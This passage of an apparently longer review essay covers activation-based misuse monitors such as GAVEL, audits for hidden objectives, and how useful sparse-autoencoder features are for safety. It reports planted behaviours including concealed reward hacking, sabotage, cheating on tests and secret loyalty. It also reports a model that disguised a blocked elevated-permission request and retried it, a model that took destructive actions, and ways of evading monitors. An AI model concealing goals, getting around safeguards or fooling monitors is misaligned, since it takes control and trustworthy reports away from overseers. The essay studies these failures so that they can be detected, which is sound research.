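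For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be below one in 1,000. A test on 500 harmless conversations is too small to establish this, because even if none causes an alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and then only one alarm in seven would be right. Ending the conversation at every alarm would mostly stop harmless users. GAVEL could still be useful as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a slower check, since it adds only about 0.6% to the time Mistral takes to generate a token.

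### Where the on and off come from

The rules in GAVEL are discrete because the classifier applies a threshold, which turns any score into one of two values. Suppose a series of payment reminders goes from a polite note to a mention of late fees, then court, then a visit to the debtor's house. The probability of "threaten" might rise from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label the court letter a threat but not the note about fees, even though the model's activations may change gradually across the series. GAVEL's success is therefore not evidence that the model itself represents threats discretely.

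This result is also not evidence for near-discrete features in Boleda's sense, which have to be small parts of the network with a causal role. The classifier reads many layers at once. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention that a rule could respond by changing the model's activations, but they tested only detection, so they don't show that the model itself uses what the classifier detects.

The meaning of a rule also depends on its detectors. In "threaten AND taxation", the definition of "threaten" includes legal and tax consequences, so a genuine reminder that late payers will be fined might meet both conditions, depending on the threshold. The name "incorrect SQL syntax" is misleading because its definition includes conditions that are always true, such as 1=1, which is valid SQL. Rozenfeld and colleagues show a harmless SQL lesson that the other methods flagged and GAVEL did not, and explain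 that GAVEL only looks for intentionally faulty code. But the rule has no element for intention, so a teacher's request for an example of a broken query would satisfy it as written.

A comparison with GPT-4 suggests that some detectors are narrower than their names imply. When GPT-4 judged the election conversations without the definitions behind the rules, it flagged none of the harmless ones. With the definitions, it flagged 30% of them, probably because "create content AND electoral politics" also describes a neutral article about an election. GAVEL flagged only 1 to 2%. Its detectors may be responding to some feature of propaganda that is not in the rule. This makes the monitor more accurate on the test, but an auditor cannot tell from the rule what triggers it.

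Another possibility is that the detectors respond to harmfulness in general. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that activation scores for regulatory compliance track a broad sense of risk, not how a rule applies to the situation. Such a detector would also do well in GAVEL's category tests, because the misuse conversations are harmful and the similar ones are not. Running each rule on the misuse conversations from the other eight categories would help test this. A phishing rule that also fired on delusional conversations would be responding to general harmfulness rather than to phishing.

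### The charge that Boolean rules are too rigid

Rozenfeld and colleagues anticipate the objection that Boolean rules are too restrictive for abstract neural concepts. They argue that having to specify exactly what counts as a violation is a strength, because safety-critical uses require definitions that people can inspect and audit. Automation and shared libraries are meant to keep rule writing manageable, and operators who disagree with a rule can change it or choose another. GAVEL can also run alongside other safeguards, so it doesn't have to cover everything.

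This is a good answer for the logic. A company can decide that an assistant may discuss elections but not write articles about them, and anyone can see that decision in the rule. However, the definition is exact only down to the elements. Whether a text counts as an article about an election still depends on a recurrent network and a threshold, and neither is easier to read than the classifiers that GAVEL is meant to improve on. An auditor would need precision and recall for each element on ordinary conversations, including near misses, as well as for the whole rule.

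The choice of elements involves a similar trade-off. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that very narrow elements make rules unwieldy, while broad ones bring back the false positives. They recommend starting from a specific misuse, such as automating a financial phone scam, and defining a few elements for it. That is sensible, but someone has to think of the misuse in advance.

### Other monitors with readable rules

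No independent team appears to have replicated GAVEL's results yet. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested a few ways of disguising misuse, and GAVEL still detected 71 to 100% of it, depending on the category and the disguise. They left evasion aimed at the cognitive elements themselves to future work. In July 2026, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* still described GAVEL as a research project. Several related systems have since appeared.

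*SCOPE* (2026) also divides a policy into narrow yes-or-no decisions, but small models make them from the transcript rather than from activations. The system turns a written policy into a program and searches for cases where the program departs from the policy. This search addresses a weakness of GAVEL's tests, whose harmless conversations may not include those that satisfy a rule by accident.

*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that lets operators set rules over probes and a transcoder through a configuration file. The reference version has probes for 15 targets on Qwen3-4B, each with its own threshold. When the system intervenes, it records the rule, the score and the threshold. An auditor can then tell a clear case from one that barely passed the threshold, which would be impossible if the system recorded only zeros and ones.

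*GateWatch* (2026) comes closest to reading rules from features. Its monitors are small Boolean circuits, apparently over SAE features, found either by searching for formulas or by training a network of logic gates. The best activation probe in its comparison is more accurate than the circuits but has no readable rule. A circuit may be short enough to check by hand, but an auditor still has to know what each input feature responds to. As with the binary dictionaries, treating features as only on or off may also leave out information in their strengths.

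## Internal features in audits for hidden objectives

GAVEL and similar monitors can only catch misuse that someone has thought of in advance. In an alignment audit, the auditor examines a model for unwanted goals or habits without knowing whether it has any or what they are. Since Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic has carried out such audits before releasing new models. Auditors question the model, search its training data if they have access, and read its activations, often through SAE features.

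### An audit with a known answer

An audit of an ordinary model does not show what the auditors missed, so Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors on a model whose hidden objective the researchers already knew. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), they gave a language model an objective based on reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

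Auditors could also find the hidden objective without SAE features. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good baseline in the same game. But outside auditors often have no access to training data, so they would need another method.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search helped most. The agent may do worse on a new model, since the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

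In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested the model and confirmed the suspicion from its answers.

### From an active feature to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often this works. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. According to their summary, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger method.

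The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

One of the models that opposed AI regulation illustrates the path from a feature to a finding:

1. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and recorded its activations in layer 50.
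2. At every token, the tool kept the 50 strongest SAE features, with their labels.
3. A language model judged whether the features at each token shared a theme, and the tool dropped the tokens where they did not.
4. The remaining labels included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems.
5. The agent suspected unusual views on AI policy and questioned the model until its answers revealed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.

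With the SAE tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But the labels only indicated a topic. A model trained to praise AI regulation might well have activated the same features, and the agent needed the model's answers to tell whether it supported or opposed regulation. Other tools did better on this model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to success in 14 runs, and two tools based only on prompting led to success in 15.

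Agents may still miss the right hypothesis when a feature's label is accurate. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE tool found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

### Questioning compared with interpretability tools

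Over all 56 models, the agent did best with tools that never look inside the network:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a plain text outside the chat format. In the second method, the model writes what a user might say, and in prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. The helper model generates many varied prompts for each method. Without the helper model, the three methods did no better than chat. Steering towards honesty, which changes the activations, often made models report faults they did not have.

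SAEs helped little on any type of model. The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were the models trained on documents and only weakly trained against confession. On the models trained more strongly against confession, the agent did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

The benchmark also can't measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm. A successful run may contain nine wrong predictions, and every model has a planted behaviour, so "nothing found" is never the correct answer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor and an AI agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless models. The human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100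 test conversations. The agent's own report identified only one saboteur. This audit was easier than the original game because the models hadn't been trained to hide, and it succeeded through reading transcripts rather than examining internal features.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find with interpretability tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied behaviours that arose in ordinary training. An AI agent looked for strange answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function that generates random numbers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code used "max" as the number of possible values and "min" as the lowest value. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after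 the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers then gave other AI agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Some agents could also read the audited model's activations through an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of the tools improved the predictions across two audited models and predicting agents from three companies.

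The SAE tool could return up to 15 features for each of 32 tokens in each of five calls, or up to 2,400 labels for one question. The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the conversation, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

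Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same tools work better on planted behaviours. Narrow training often leaves concepts in the activations that are absent from the prompt, and an auditor can look for these. For example, features for AI regulation stand out when the prompts are generic. In the Gemma example, the cause was in the prompt itself, so features for "max" and "min" would not look suspicious.

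The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This restriction made the test more demanding, and it means the findings are evidence against establishing causes by reading activations, but not against causal interventions.

### Features in system cards

The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (April 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes using internal features to interpret rare episodes in which earlier versions of the model broke a restriction and tried to hide it. In one episode, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. The card reports that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion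 were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, says that the SAE came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally. Gradient-based estimates need checking, since they missed important number features in Gemma and Llama. *Section 4a*, another summary of the card, reports that the overall assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

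Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

In a blog post about their study, Karvonen and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, discuss the limits of such conclusions. They give the example of a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise, and activations alone do not establish this causal link. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tool's findings with what a reader could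 learn from the transcript alone.

This comparison matters for the concealment features because a feature that responds to the topic of concealment would be active on a transcript in which a model disguises a request, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Researchers also often read the activations after the model has acted, and Karvonen and colleagues note that a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

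Anthropic did use interventions to study a different property, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company suppressed the internal representations of this property to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Unlike a list of active features, this intervention directly tests whether the representations affect behaviour.

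### Detecting a concept that is already known

If SAE features matched the concepts that matter for safety, they should also make good detectors. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared probes that use a few SAE features with ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation vector. They expected the SAE probes to do better on new kinds of prompts, because a probe with few inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental cues.

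Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test prompts included jailbreaks (additions meant to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Others combined dangerous-looking text with a harmless request, such as finding synonyms, so a probe that merely reacted to alarming words would fail. The linear probes did better than the SAE probes. Training the SAEs on the model's own chat answers improved the SAE probes, but they still didn't catch up. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and gave basic research on them a lower priority.

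Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x})\right|$$

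Here $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the activation vectors of the positive and negative training examples, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. They trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features with the highest $\Delta_i$. They then tested whether adding this probe as an option alongside five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score for the final test.

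With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often did worse than ordinary probes.

One of these tasks does show a benefit of readable features. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was then tested on another language. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one, the AUC on the other language rose by 0.024. A single condition that a person can check worked better than eight features, but a living room is a far simpler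 concept than harmful intent.

An SAE probe is at a disadvantage because it cannot use information the dictionary leaves in the error term. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that tests on clean, well-labelled data may underestimate how well SAEs work in practice. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the question, but real data are often messier than benchmarks. However, Kantamneni and colleagues' results on mislabelled and altered data are evidence against this objection.

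### Discovery as the better use

*Position* (2025) argues that these negative results concern the wrong kind of task. A detector starts from a concept already chosen, whereas SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts. For example, an auditor might use SAEs to discover an unexpected cue that biases a model's decisions.

DeepMind's experience partly supports this. SAE features had helped the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which also kept the linear probes from learning them. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, wrote in an exchange with Marks that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could reveal similar problems in datasets.

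The distinction explains why a poor detector may still be useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that SAEs are better at discovery than the alternatives. On AuditBench, a discovery task, SAEs were little better than chat and much worse than the best prompting tools.

Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in finding unanticipated problems. He argues that more of it lies in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the process of interest. His example is a model that might tell people either what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct. When the two beliefs agree, the answers are identical, so labelled examples of those answers cannot be used to train a probe to distinguish the two behaviours.

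### Evidence for a hypothesis, or a rule

The auditors in these studies use features as leads. A lead that is usually wrong can still be useful if it takes little effort to check. For example, an agent that asks a few questions about AI policy and finds nothing has wasted little effort. Auditors can therefore use features this way without knowing how often the feature is active in models without the behaviour, or how many hidden behaviours have no matching feature.

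An auditor would need to know both the recall and the precision of a rule such as "if the concealment feature exceeds a certain strength just before an action, the model is hiding that action". If the feature exceeded this strength in 18 of 20 known cover-ups, the recall would be 90%. The precision would remain unknown until someone ran the same test on ordinary sessions, including those about crime stories, surprise parties and code that hides a password, where the feature might be active even though the model is hiding nothing. The system card passages start from suspicious episodes, so they can't be used to estimate precision.

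If a rule's coverage were known, it would also be informative when a feature stays off. At present, when an audit finds no alarming features, the model may have no hidden objective, but the relevant feature may also have been absorbed into a more specific one, or an SAE trained with a different random seed might have contained it. For a laboratory deciding whether to release a model, having no lead is a greater problem than having one that needs checking, because auditors can follow up a lead with questions.

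The agent found the most rule-like statement in these audits by editing prompts, without reading any activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, parameter names trigger Gemma's error when they suggest a range, while neutral names suppress it. The statement is rule-like because anyone can check its condition and its effect was measured.

### From number and tense to deception

The experiments on grammatical number give an auditor some reason to expect a readable signal for "plural", but much less reason to expect one for "deceptive". Boleda's account, which puts word meaning nearer the continuous end of the spectrum from discrete to continuous, does not predict an on/off feature for intent.

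Training may also do less to produce one consistent signal for deception than for grammatical number. Many English sentences require a choice between "is" and "are", and the next token in the training text shows which is correct. Deception has no word form of its own, and a lie can consist of the same words as an honest mistake.

Researchers also can't easily build minimal pairs of mistakes and lies. Replacing "key" with "keys" changes the number of the subject and little else. To turn a mistake into a lie, they would have to change what the model represents as true while leaving the text the same. Without such pairs, they can't measure how well a feature separates the two cases in the way Solinsky and Pakhomov did for singular and plural.

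The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts. A reader of their report suggested that the model may instead have its own concept, which matches the human one in most cases but not all. Similar mismatches occur in grammar, such as the Pythia neuron that fires on passive verbs and also on neighbouring prepositions. Researchers can detect those mismatches by comparing them with linguists' categories, but they have no comparable standard for deception.

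A model may also have an incentive to hide its intentions, but it has no reason to hide that a noun is plural. Activation tools gave weaker results on AuditBench's most secretive models, which is a reason for caution about using them to detect hidden intentions. However, the training that made those models secretive targeted what they said rather than their activations.

The methods used to study grammatical features are easier to transfer to audits than the findings. To test whether a feature represents "concealing an action", a researcher could lower it to a value from ordinary sessions and observe whether the model stops hiding what it does. The result would need careful interpretation, because the model might stop writing about concealment in its reasoning but continue to conceal its actions. It would then look safer to anyone who relied on the transcript.
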